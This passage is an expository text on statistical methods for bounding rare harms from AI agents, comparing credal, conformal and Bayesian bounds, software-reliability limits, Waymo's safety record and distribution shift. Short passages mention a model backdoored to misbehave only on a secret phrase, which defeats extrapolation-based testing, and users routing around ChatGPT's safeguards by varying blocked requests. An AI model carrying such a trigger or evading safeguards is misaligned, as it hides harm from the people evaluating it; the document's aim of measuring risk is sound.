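Walley's compromise, the imprecise Dirichlet model, gives up a little of the ignorance so that learning can begin. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over the probabilities of several outcomes. For a yes-or-no harm, it needs two numbers: a prior guess $t$ at the harm rate, and a strength $s$, which says how many observations the guess is worth. If $m$ of $n$ logged actions are harmful, the probability that the next one is harmful is

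$$\frac{st + m}{s + n}.$$

This is the share of harmful actions in the log after adding $s$ imaginary actions, a fraction $t$ of them harmful. Walley fixes $s$ and lets $t$ be anything between 0 and 1, so the lower probability is $m/(s+n)$ and the upper probability is $(s+m)/(s+n)$. Before any data, these are 0 and 1.

*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) presents Walley's example of a closed bag of coloured marbles. Six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With $s = 1$, the probability that the next marble is red is between 1/7 and 2/7. Counting blue and green as a single colour does not change these bounds.

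For the company's clean log of 10,000 actions, the upper probability with $s = 1$ is 1 in 10,001. The exchangeability argument gave the same figure without a prior.

### How many observations ignorance is worth

The agreement depends on $s = 1$, and data cannot settle the value of $s$. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) notes that Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2. For a yes-or-no harm, the set with $s = 1$ includes the Jeffreys prior, and the set with $s = 2$ includes the flat prior. Raising $s$ from 1 to 2 doubles the upper probability after a log with no recorded harm, from 0.01% to 0.02%.

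Some think even 2 is too low. With $s = 2$, only 18 trials without a failure bring the upper probability down from 100% to 10%. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which concerns components that fail together, concludes that this is too fast when the data contain no failures. Benavoli and colleagues chose a lower value for their test, about 0.41, so that the first pair of observations would halve the gap between the lower and upper expectations. As $s$ approaches 0, the model gives no probability to anything outside the data, so a log with no harm in it would imply that harm is impossible.

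Other researchers restrict the set differently. Some software-reliability engineers, for example, fix a few beliefs and take the worst prior that fits them. Coolen and Augustin's *Learning from multinomial data* uses no prior. Its model gives lower and upper probabilities for the next observation based on past ones, without assuming how many kinds of outcome exist.

Imperfect labels cause a worse problem. Piatti and colleagues proved that if every label has some chance of being wrong, however small, the imprecise Dirichlet model's upper probability of real harm stays at 100% whatever the log contains. One harmless action rules out a harm rate of 100% only if its label is certain to be correct. Walley's set includes priors so concentrated near a 100% rate that, even after 10,000 actions are labelled harmless, 10,000 reviewing errors in a row remain more probable than a low rate. Piatti and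 colleagues conclude that researchers should look for starting beliefs that are weak but stronger than Walley's.

The frequentist bound remains useful when reviewers make errors. If they miss at most 20% of harmful actions, the rate of actions they label harmful is at least 0.8 times the true harm rate. The rule of three limits the labelled rate to 0.03%, so the true rate is at most 0.0375%, still at 95% confidence. The same error rate barely changes the coverage bound but makes the credal bound vacuous, which counts against using near-ignorance for real harms that people have to judge.

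### The same average as conformal risk control

Where the labels are the quantity of interest, the match with conformal methods extends well beyond clean logs. Benavoli and colleagues generalised Walley's model from counts to any bounded loss. They used the Dirichlet process, a prior over whole distributions that has a strength $s$ and a prior guess at the distribution. They fixed $s$ and let the guess be any distribution at all. After $n$ independent losses $L_1, \dots, L_n$ with a maximum of $B$, the upper expected loss is

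$$\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_n + sB}{n+s}.$$

With $s = 1$, this is the average that conformal risk control compares with its target. At a target of 0.1%, both methods therefore allow nine harmful actions in the company's log, while the credal rule with $s = 2$ would allow eight.

The extra $B$ has a different meaning in each derivation. In the conformal proof, it is the loss of the unseen next action, which is set to the maximum. In the credal derivation, it comes from the prior, which counts as one observation. The most pessimistic prior in the set puts that observation at the maximum loss.

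### Conformal prediction as Bayesian quadrature

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, derived the same average in a third way, and their version also yields the 95% bounds. Sorting all the losses that a guardrail's future decisions might cause from lowest to highest, and plotting them over the interval from 0 to 1, gives a rising curve. The area under the curve is the expected loss. Each calibration case gives the height of one point on this curve, but not its position along the interval.

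Bayesian quadrature is a way to estimate an area from a few points by putting a prior on the possible curves. Snell and Griffiths avoid choosing a prior by taking the worst curve through the points. A curve that never falls can be no higher between two neighbouring points than it is at the right-hand one, and after the last point it can be no higher than $B$. If $U_1, \dots, U_{n+1}$ are the gaps between neighbouring positions, including the two ends of the interval, and $L_{(1)} \le \dots \le L_{(n)}$ are the sorted losses, the area is at most

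$$L^+ = U_1 L_{(1)} + \dots + U_n L_{(n)} + U_{n+1} B.$$

The company does not know the gaps, but it knows their distribution if the draws are independent and come from a continuous distribution. The positions are then $n$ independent, uniformly distributed points on the interval, whatever the loss distribution. The gaps therefore follow a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1, and each has an average length of $1/(n+1)$. Replacing the gaps with their averages gives the conformal average again. Snell and Griffiths conclude that conformal risk control uses only the mean of $L^+$ to choose its threshold.

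The 95% point of $L^+$ gives the rule of three. After a clean log every observed loss is zero, so with $B = 1$ only the last gap contributes to $L^+$. That gap is longer than $x$ when all $n$ points fall below $1 - x$, which has probability $(1-x)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives the equation that led to $3/n$. For a guardrail that lets some harmful actions through in a log of 10,000, the mean and the 95% point of $L^+$ are as follows.

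| Harmful actions let through | Mean of $L^+$ | 95% point of $L^+$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.020% | 0.047% |
| 2 | 0.030% | 0.063% |
| 4 | 0.050% | 0.092% |
| 9 | 0.100% | 0.157% |

Keeping the mean at or below a target of 0.1% allows nine harmful actions, the same number as conformal risk control, while keeping the 95% point at or below it allows four, the same number as Learn Then Test. The two frequentist guarantees therefore correspond to the mean and the 95% point of one distribution.

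Snell and Griffiths describe their bound as valid for any prior, but it can fail when the prior is strong. Someone who was certain that the harm rate is 0.05% would still be certain of it after a clean log, and would give no probability to a rate below 0.03%. The derivation avoids this case because it takes the worst curve for given positions, and then uses the distribution that the gaps had before anyone saw the losses. A strong prior would change that distribution. Work by Benavoli and colleagues suggests a safer reading. In their model with $s = 1$, the most pessimistic prior gives exactly the weighted sum $L^+$. The table therefore gives the worst case over all priors in that family that are worth one observation, a much smaller set than all priors.

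### What control in expectation misses

Snell and Griffiths use this distribution to criticise guarantees that hold only on average over calibration sets. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who imagined an astronaut about to leave for Mars. The astronaut wants to know the probability that this vehicle will last the trip, so a confidence statement about the average of an imaginary population of vehicles is of little use. Similarly, a company wants to know the risk given the log it has.

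Their proposed rule picks the least cautious setting at which $L^+$ stays below the target with 95% probability. In a simulation with ten calibration cases, a target loss of 0.4 and 10,000 repetitions, conformal risk control exceeded the target in 20.92% of trials and the new rule in 0.11%. The new rule was far more cautious than necessary, since its design allows it to exceed the target in 5% of trials. Its average loss was 0.18, compared with 0.34 for conformal risk control.

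The second experiment used MS-COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects in them. The task was to list the objects in each photograph without missing too many. Each of 10,000 random splits used 1,000 photographs for calibration and 3,952 for testing.

| Method | Splits that exceeded the target | Average number of objects listed |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
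| Snell and Griffiths, 95% | 5.11% | 3.04 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | 0.0% | 3.57 |

Cutting the failures from 44% to 5% was well worth an extra 0.11 objects per photograph. The comparison with risk-controlling prediction sets is less decisive, because that baseline used Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how much the losses vary and is often loose. A tighter frequentist bound might have closed much of the gap. For yes-or-no harms, it closes the gap completely, as the table for the company's log shows.

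The experiments also weaken the philosophical point. Snell and Griffiths judge their Bayesian rule by how often it exceeds the target over thousands of repeated draws, which is a frequentist test. The results are a good argument for asking for 95% confidence instead of control on average, but a company can do that without using Bayesian methods.

### Prediction sets as credal sets

The correspondence also runs from conformal prediction to a set of probabilities. Caprio and colleagues build on a result by the statisticians Leonardo Cella and Ryan Martin. Conformal prediction can give every possible outcome a plausibility, which is the share of cases, counting the new one, that are at least as unusual as that outcome would be. The prediction set contains the outcomes with a plausibility above $\alpha$. Cella and Martin define the upper probability of an event as the plausibility of its most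 plausible outcome, which requires at least one outcome to have a plausibility of 1. The credal set consists of all distributions that give no event more than its upper probability.

Caprio and colleagues work through an example with 100 observations (20 A, 30 B and 50 C) in which rarer outcomes count as more unusual. This example can be compared with the imprecise Dirichlet model with $s = 1$.

| Outcome | Times observed | Conformal lower and upper probability | Imprecise Dirichlet, $s = 1$ |
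|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 to 21/101 | 20/101 to 21/101 |
| B | 30 | 0 to 51/101 | 30/101 to 31/101 |
| C | 50 | 50/101 to 1 | 50/101 to 51/101 |

The upper probabilities agree for A, the most unusual outcome. If the company ranks harm as the most unusual outcome, the conformal upper probability of harm is once again $(m+1)/(n+1)$. The conformal set is much looser for the common outcomes. It includes the distribution that gives C probability 1, although half of the observations were not C.

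Caprio and colleagues' main theorem is that the conformal prediction set equals the credal set's imprecise highest density region, which is the smallest collection of outcomes that has probability at least $1-\alpha$ under every distribution in the credal set. With $\alpha = 25\%$, both methods return B and C, since these two together have probability at least 80/101, or 79%, under every distribution in the set. The theorem lets people who reason with credal sets use conformal prediction without having to choose a credal set by hand.

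Caprio and colleagues also conclude that this credal set contains the true distribution, so nobody has to assume that it does. That conclusion is too strong, because a set built from one log can exclude the true distribution. Suppose the true probability of A is 25% and the other two outcomes are more common. In about 46% of samples of 100, A turns up 24 times or fewer, and its upper probability is then below 25%. The 75% coverage in the example holds only on average over possible logs.

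Conformal prediction learns even though it seems to start from complete ignorance, which should make learning impossible. Caprio and colleagues conjecture that it manages this by giving up part of coherence, Walley's standard of internal consistency for lower and upper probabilities. They leave open how to combine the practical power of conformal prediction with the consistency of Walley's theory.

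### Calibrating a credal model

A company can use a credal model and calibrate it too. *CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that predicts numbers, such as the cost of an action in dollars. It starts with a Bayesian model and draws many versions of it from the posterior. Each version gives its own 90% interval for a given action. CREDO discards the most extreme lower and upper ends of these intervals. The lowest and highest ends that remain form an envelope, which is wide where the versions disagree.

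The envelope has no coverage guarantee, so CREDO measures how far the true values in a calibration set lie outside their envelopes and applies split conformal prediction to these distances. If an envelope runs from \$200 to \$900 and the correction is \$50, the final interval runs from \$150 to \$950. Under exchangeability, the final intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average, even if the prior is bad. An adaptive version discards fewer extremes where training data are sparse.

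Cabezas and colleagues compared CREDO with five other conformal methods on 12 datasets of between 1,030 and 54,000 cases. Both versions of CREDO reached the 90% coverage target. On a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses, the adaptive version was among the best on nine of the 12 datasets. It also tended to lengthen its intervals more for unusual cases. On the smallest dataset, its intervals for unusual cases were 1.15 times as long as those for ordinary ones, while four of the five other methods gave unusual cases shorter intervals. On the electric dataset, however, CREDO's intervals were slightly shorter for unusual cases.

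This is useful for the company because the large deletion would probably get a wide interval, while a plain conformal method might treat it like any other. But the coverage guarantee holds on average across cases, so the extra width for the large deletion is only as reliable as the Bayesian model. At an error rate low enough for rare harms, the correction would also depend on very few cases. With 10,000 calibration cases and an error rate of 0.1%, it equals the tenth-largest miss.

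### Agreement under one assumption

All of these agreements require the next action to come from the same source as the log. Benavoli and colleagues assume independent draws from one distribution, as do Snell and Griffiths. Caprio and colleagues assume only exchangeability, but they explicitly exclude a shift in the distribution. Because the derivations share this assumption, their agreement is not evidence that it holds, and if it fails they all give the same wrong number.

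From the 30 small deletions, the imprecise Dirichlet model with $s = 1$ gives an upper probability of 1/31, or 3.2%. Conformal risk control gives the same average, and the 95% point is again the 10% from the rule of three. All three numbers apply to another deletion of a few files, so the agreement between the methods is of little use for the large deletion.

The set of priors over storage theories gave an upper probability of 11.6% for the large deletion, and 60% once each theory was taken on its own. These figures were possible because someone had described what a small bin does with a large directory, which is the kind of knowledge that a world model in guaranteed-safe AI is meant to contain. A credal set can also include theories in which next month differs from this one, and its upper probability will rise to account for them, but the company has to think of those theories first. A fourth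 theory, in which very large deletions trigger an automatic purge of the backups, would raise the upper probability again, and 30 small deletions give no information about whether to include it.

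## Harms too rare to appear in the data

Frequentist and Bayesian methods agree closely about harms that appear occasionally in the log, but disagree about harms that have never happened. From a log of $n$ actions with no harms, a frequentist can certify a harm rate no lower than about $3/n$. A Bayesian with the same log can report a bound a hundred times lower, and may well be right, but the extra certainty must come from the prior.

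The table shows how many harmless trials a frequentist needs to meet a given target. The last column shows how long those trials would take if the company's agent performed 10,000 actions a day and reviewers checked every one.

| Target harm rate | Harmless trials, 95% confidence | Harmless trials, 99% confidence | Time at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3 days |
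| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 10 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 820 years |

A guarantee that holds only on average needs about a third as many trials, which still means 270 years for one in a billion.

Some older industries set targets in the bottom row or below it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours for civil transport aircraft, which excludes software faults. For a safety-critical processor on urban trains, the limit is one failure per trillion hours. These targets look less extreme when the size of the fleet is taken into account. At one catastrophic failure per billion hours, 1,000 aircraft still have about a 10% chance of at least one in 30 years. A million copies of an AI agent running around the clock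 would accumulate 8.8 billion hours a year, and at the same rate would have about nine catastrophic failures a year.

### Testing software for a billion hours

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software as a black box, by feeding it inputs and checking its outputs. In their example, the software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and a sound estimate needs more than one failure.

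Butler and Finelli thought that test budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies of a flight computer. Copies of an AI agent are far cheaper, and a million of them would complete 10 billion hours of testing in 14 months. But each copy needs fresh, realistic situations, because the company learns little about other scenarios by repeating one a million times. Somebody also has to judge every result, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. For a harm such as a quiet disclosure of private data, the judging may be the most expensive part of the test.

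Fixing faults as they are found does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a reliability growth model, a curve that predicts how the failure rate falls as programmers fix each fault, to data from six programs. For one program, the curve predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures show up first, so each remaining fault is harder to find and removing it helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious company would restart its count of harmless trials after every update.

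The company could also try to reach low rates by stacking guardrails. If two guardrails each miss one harmful action in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same action only once in a million. The company could check each guardrail with a few thousand harmful test cases. Both papers reject the independence assumption, which engineers had made about programs that separate teams wrote for the same task. Littlewood and Strigini note that such programs tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose 1% of harmful actions are hard to recognise, and each guardrail misses a tenth of those at random and nothing else. Each guardrail then misses one harmful action in 1,000, but both miss one in 10,000, 100 times as many as if their misses were independent. Measuring this overlap takes as many cases as testing the pair as a single system.

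Littlewood and Strigini, who prefer Bayesian methods, reached the same conclusion with them. Under one particular prior that represents complete ignorance, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has a probability of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of running for another $t$ hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and an even chance of a billion more requires a billion already observed. A developer's track record has a similar limit. If ten earlier products all met their targets, someone who began with no opinion should give the next one a probability of 11/12 of meeting its target, which leaves about an 8% chance of falling short.

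They accept that extremely reliable systems exist. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But they argue that nobody can demonstrate such reliability in advance. Engineering standards partly reflect this view. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to show that way.

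### 271 million miles

Road deaths are a useful test of these arguments because they are rare per mile, but a large fleet can drive the distance needed to bound their rate. In a 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to drive that far. Stricter comparisons could take hundreds of billions of miles, so they concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before their release.

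By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in the report. They drove those miles as a ride-hailing service, so the evidence that was supposed to justify deployment was collected during deployment.

At least two people died in crashes involving these cars during that period. In January 2025, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. In September 2025, a motorcycle hit the rear of a Waymo that was entering a parking lot, and the rider landed in front of another car and later died in hospital. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes that death in a review of 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag.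 In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. CBS News's *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death, in Dallas in August 2026, after the June cut-off.

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its category "serious injury or worse" includes deaths, and the published figures imply three crashes in that category. That number may omit crashes for which Waymo could not obtain a police report.

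With no deaths, 271.3 million miles would have given an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly below the American rate of 1.20 in 2024. With two deaths, the bound is 2.32, almost double the American rate. The comparison is rough because Waymo drives mainly on city streets, and its record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, whereas the national rate counts each death once however many vehicles were involved. The miles also come from many software versions, which Waymo pools because splitting them would leave too little data.

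Even a better comparison would not show whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than the national average. If they were equally deadly, there would be a 37% chance of two or fewer deaths over this distance. If they were 82% less deadly, matching Waymo's reduction in crashes with injuries, there would be a 12% chance of two or more. The number of deaths is compatible with both rates, even though this is one of the largest driving records of any driverless fleet.

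### How much of the certainty comes from the prior

An analyst could combine the company's 10,000 harmless actions with either the flat prior or a Beta distribution (a Dirichlet distribution for a yes-or-no event) with parameters 1 and 999,999, which has an average of one in a million.

| | Flat prior | Prior centred on 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate before the log | 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
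| Average harm rate after the log | 1 in 10,002 | 1 in 1,010,000 |
| 95% upper limit after the log | 300 in a million | 2.97 in a million |
| Probability that the rate is below 1 in a million, before | 0.0001% | 63.2% |
| Probability that the rate is below 1 in a million, after | 1.0% | 63.6% |

The upper limits differ by a factor of 100 almost entirely because of the priors. The optimistic prior is equivalent to a flat prior updated on 999,998 harmless actions, and the 10,000 real actions add only about 1% to that imaginary record. With the flat prior, nearly all the information comes from the data. A credal set containing both priors would give the larger limit, 300 in a million.

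The answer can depend on details that nobody thought about. Suppose an engineer gives a 50% chance that the harm is impossible, perhaps because the agent has no permission to cause it, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all rates. After the clean log of 10,000 actions, the probability that the harm is impossible is 99.99%. If the engineer instead puts the other 50% on a rate of one in 100,000, the same log raises the probability only from 50% to 52.5%. The results differ because almost all the rates in the first case are high enough for 10,000 harmless actions to rule out. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that such extra assumptions can lead to "dangerously unsound reasoning" when there are few or no failures.

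### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and other software reliability researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference in response to this problem. Engineers can seldom justify a whole prior, but they may be able to defend one or two statements about it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the typical form, which is a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is below some level, together with a lowest possible failure rate. Infinitely many priors are consistent with those statements. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion that any of these priors leads to.

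Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that its harm rate is below one in 10,000. Before the log, it can defend 90% confidence that the rate is at most one in 100,000. The worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly one in 100,000, since a clean log is less probable there than at any lower rate. It puts the other 10% just above one in 10,000, since among the unacceptable rates that is where a clean log is most probable. For a clean log of $n$ actions, a belief $\theta$ in the low rate $\varepsilon$, and a target $t$, the confidence that the rate meets the target is

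$$\frac{\theta e^{-n\varepsilon}}{\theta e^{-n\varepsilon} + (1-\theta)e^{-nt}}.$$

With 10,000 harmless actions, this confidence is 95.7%. The company would reach 95% after about 8,300 actions, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three, which uses no prior belief. If it had started with only 50% confidence in the low rate, it would need about 32,700, more than under the rule of three. This fits the assessment in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* that the method could make testing feasible for people who already have fairly high confidence.

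The saving also matters less at lower targets. If the target is one in a million and the company is 90% confident of one in 10 million, it still needs 830,000 harmless actions, and a log of 10,000 raises its confidence from 90% to 90.1%. If its only belief is 90% confidence that the rate meets the target itself, no number of harmless actions can raise that confidence, because the worst prior then puts all the weight immediately on either side of the target, where the rates are too close for the data to distinguish.

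In the first example, if the company also believes that the rate is at least one in a million, one harmful action in a log of 10,000 reduces its confidence from 90% to about 20%. Without that lower limit, its confidence would drop to zero, because the worst prior could put the 90% on a rate so close to zero that even one harm would be practically impossible. The 2019 and 2020 papers allow for observed failures because, as both note, AI systems do fail in operation.

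The method protects a company from unexamined details in a prior, but it cannot correct an overconfident starting belief. Experience with similar systems could support a starting belief of 90%. By Littlewood and Strigini's arithmetic, if ten earlier agents all met a rate of one harm in 100,000 actions, that would justify 92% confidence that the next one will too, provided it is similar enough. But verifying that rate for each earlier agent takes about 300,000 harmless actions.

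Companies can also gather evidence as they expand use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator releases a system in stages and uses conservative Bayesian inference to set a lower limit on the chance of no failures in the next period. Suppose a company is 90% confident that its agent cannot cause a certain harm at all. After 10,000 harmless actions, the chance of harm is at most 0.37% over the next 1,000 actions and 2.6% over the next 10,000, even under the worst prior consistent with that belief. Someone with no prior belief, using Littlewood and Strigini's formula, would get 9% and 50%.

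The worst prior allows a 10% chance of harm on the first action, so the first stage needs close supervision. Software updates are another complication, and the 2026 paper cites work that carries evidence over from the old version to the new one by assuming that the update improved the system.

### Learning from events that happen more often

A company can bound the rate of a rare harm with less data if it knows how the harm comes about. Suppose an agent can cause an unrecoverable loss only by deleting something outside its assigned folder. This precursor happened five times in the log of 10,000 actions, and the company restored the files each time. The upper bound on the precursor's rate is 0.117% at 97.5% confidence. The company then stages 3,000 such deletions in a copy of its system and restores the files every time, which bounds the chance of a loss after a precursor at 0.123%, also at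 97.5% confidence. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most 1.4 losses per million actions, with 95% confidence. Without using the precursor, the company would have needed about 2.1 million actions with no losses to get the same bound.

The multiplication is valid only if every loss goes through the precursor and the staged deletions resemble real ones, assumptions that amount to a small world model. Neither number would include a loss by another route, such as the agent overwriting files inside its own folder.

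Waymo's safety record also relies on frequent events. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 82% fewer that set off an airbag and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, independently found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. These rates are precise because there are many events. Waymo's figures imply 183 crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had about 1,024.

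Estimating deaths from injuries requires an assumption about the proportion of crashes that are severe. In Waymo's human benchmark, about 5.7% of injury crashes are serious. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, but there were three. The human proportion overestimated serious crashes here, but it could just as easily underestimate them for a system that avoids minor collisions and handles a few severe situations badly. The reduction in injury crashes also varies by type, from 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections to 48% for rear-end crashes.

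### Looking where the danger is

Importance sampling speeds up testing by drawing dangerous cases more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose one action in 10,000 is a large deletion. A tester runs 10,000 actions, half of them large deletions, and finds that five of the deletions lose data. That is one loss per 1,000 large deletions, or one per 10 million actions in ordinary traffic. Finding five such losses in ordinary traffic would have taken about 50 million actions. The tester must know how often large deletions happen in practice, and a tenfold error in that frequency causes a tenfold error in the estimated harm rate.

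This gives a good estimate of the harm from large deletions, but it does not by itself give a tight bound on all harm. The other 5,000 test actions were ordinary, and if none was harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the harm rate of ordinary actions. Almost all of the agent's actions are ordinary, so the bound on its overall harm rate is also roughly 0.06%, twice the 0.03% that a plain sample of 10,000 harmless actions would give. A smaller bound requires the further assumption that ordinary actions are harmless.

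Waymo has used a related approach. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. People die in these situations, so a simulated mile in them is far more informative than an ordinary one.

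But the list of situations comes from human mistakes, and a machine may make different ones. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Two other vehicles collided as one tried to get around it, and a pickup truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two passengers complained of back pain. A library of fatal human crashes would be unlikely to include a working car that stops on a freeway for more than two minutes because it is not allowed to continue.

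### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Testers can estimate the probability that a language model will respond harmfully to a particular request, even if that probability is too low for a harmful response to appear in a few tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls this the request's elicitation probability. The method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a test set to forecast the maximum across a much larger number of requests. It relies on extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maximum values, which engineers also use to estimate a 100-year flood from a few decades of river records.

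A simple version of the extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of one divided by the worst request's elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 100,000. The logarithm has fallen from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 1.2. On that trend, the worst of 100,000 requests would have a probability of about one in 3,000, and the worst of a million about one in 780. If the testers had sent each of the 1,000 requests only once, they would almost certainly have seen no harm, and the rule of three would have given a bound of 0.3% without showing the trend.

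In the paper's tests, such forecasts predicted behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to a thousand times as many requests as in the evaluation. The paper does not test how well each extreme-value curve fits, check whether the evaluation set captures the behaviour of the tail, or estimate uncertainty, and it leaves these for later work. Without uncertainty estimates, the forecast is not a bound on harm, since nobody has said how often it will be too low.

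The main alternative is to search for a request that triggers the harm. The paper notes that such a search can turn up requests too unusual ever to occur in practice, and can miss real ones by searching in the wrong place. Extrapolation can also miss harms. For example, if a model misbehaves only when a request contains a secret phrase, ordinary requests may all have tiny elicitation probabilities, with no upward trend before the first request containing the phrase. The paper suggests that a company could also track the highest elicitation probability during deployment and forecast how much longer deployment can continue at low risk. Because these forecasts use data from real requests, they are less vulnerable to differences between test requests and real ones.

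### Losses with no upper limit

These methods all bound the probability of a harm. The expected harm also depends on the harm's size, and if that size has no limit, no distribution-free method can bound the expected harm, however much data the company has.

Suppose a formula turns any log of 10,000 independent losses into an upper bound on the expected loss per action, and the bound is guaranteed to be correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution. For a log with no losses, the formula gives, say, \$50. Now consider an agent that usually causes no loss but destroys \$1 billion in one action out of every million. Its expected loss is \$1,000 per action, but about 99% of its logs contain no loss, so the formula gives \$50 and is wrong about 99% of the time. Any higher finite bound would fail for a large enough rare loss, and a longer log would not help because the loss could be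 rarer and larger to match. The guarantee can therefore hold only if the formula gives an infinite bound for a log with no losses.

By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the company can still conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of actions will cause a loss larger than the largest one in its log. But it cannot bound the size of those losses from the log.

A finite bound on expected loss requires an assumption about the size of losses. Conformal risk control assumes a cap, which is why the floor was \$100 per action for losses of up to \$1 million. Where the worst case is a catastrophe for humanity, the cap is so high that the bound is useless. With a cap of 8 billion deaths, the lowest expected loss the company could certify after 10,000 harmless actions is about 800,000 deaths per action.

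A weaker assumption limits the average of the squared losses instead. If the square root of that average is at most \$10,000, the unseen 0.03% of actions add at most \$173 to the expected loss per action. But a log with no large losses cannot confirm the limit.

Bayesian and credal methods depend on the same kind of assumption. Suppose a prior says that the probability of a loss above a given size halves each time the size doubles. The expected loss is then infinite, even if any loss is very unlikely. If the probability falls to a quarter with each doubling, the expected loss is finite. A log without losses contains no information about which pattern is right, so the prior determines whether the expected loss is finite. A credal set that includes both patterns gives an infinite upper bound on the expected loss.

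The company can enforce a cap on some harms instead of assuming one. If the payment system refuses any transfer above \$10,000, no single transfer can lose more than that, whatever the agent attempts. The lowest expected loss that the company can certify from 10,000 harmless transfers then falls to about \$1 per transfer. Nobody can set a similar limit on the damage from a biological weapon that an agent helps someone make.

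## When deployment differs from the calibration data

A bound calculated from a log of an AI agent's actions may not hold when conditions change, because its proof requires the logged actions and the next action to be exchangeable. A transfer limit doesn't depend on that condition, so it still works even if next month is completely different from this one. In everyday use, exchangeability can fail in at least four ways.

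### How a log stops being representative

Coverage can fall below its target when deployment data differ from the calibration data. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022), Barber, Candès and colleagues applied ordinary conformal prediction to two and a half years of Australian electricity data, predicting how much power flowed between two states. The target was 90% coverage, but the method achieved 85.2% because the flows were noisier in the middle of the period than at either end. When they shuffled the same data, which makes them exchangeable, coverage was 89.9%. They also used only counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how votes in the remaining counties changed between the 2016 and 2020 US elections, much as a forecaster does on election night, and coverage fell to 74.3%.

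Most requests in a calibration log come from people who were not trying to defeat the guardrail, but once the system is public, some people will try. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release and that users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Attackers also adapt, varying blocked requests until one gets through.

The system's own actions can change the cases it later faces. Suppose the company retrains its agent every week on the actions that reviewers liked best. The retrained agent proposes different actions, so the old agent's log no longer represents them. Statisticians call this feedback covariate shift. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) contrasts it with ordinary covariate shift, where the new distribution does not depend on the data already collected. An agent can also change people's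 behaviour. Staff who see it tidy directories reliably may stop keeping their own backups, and then the same deletion does more damage than it did when the company logged it.

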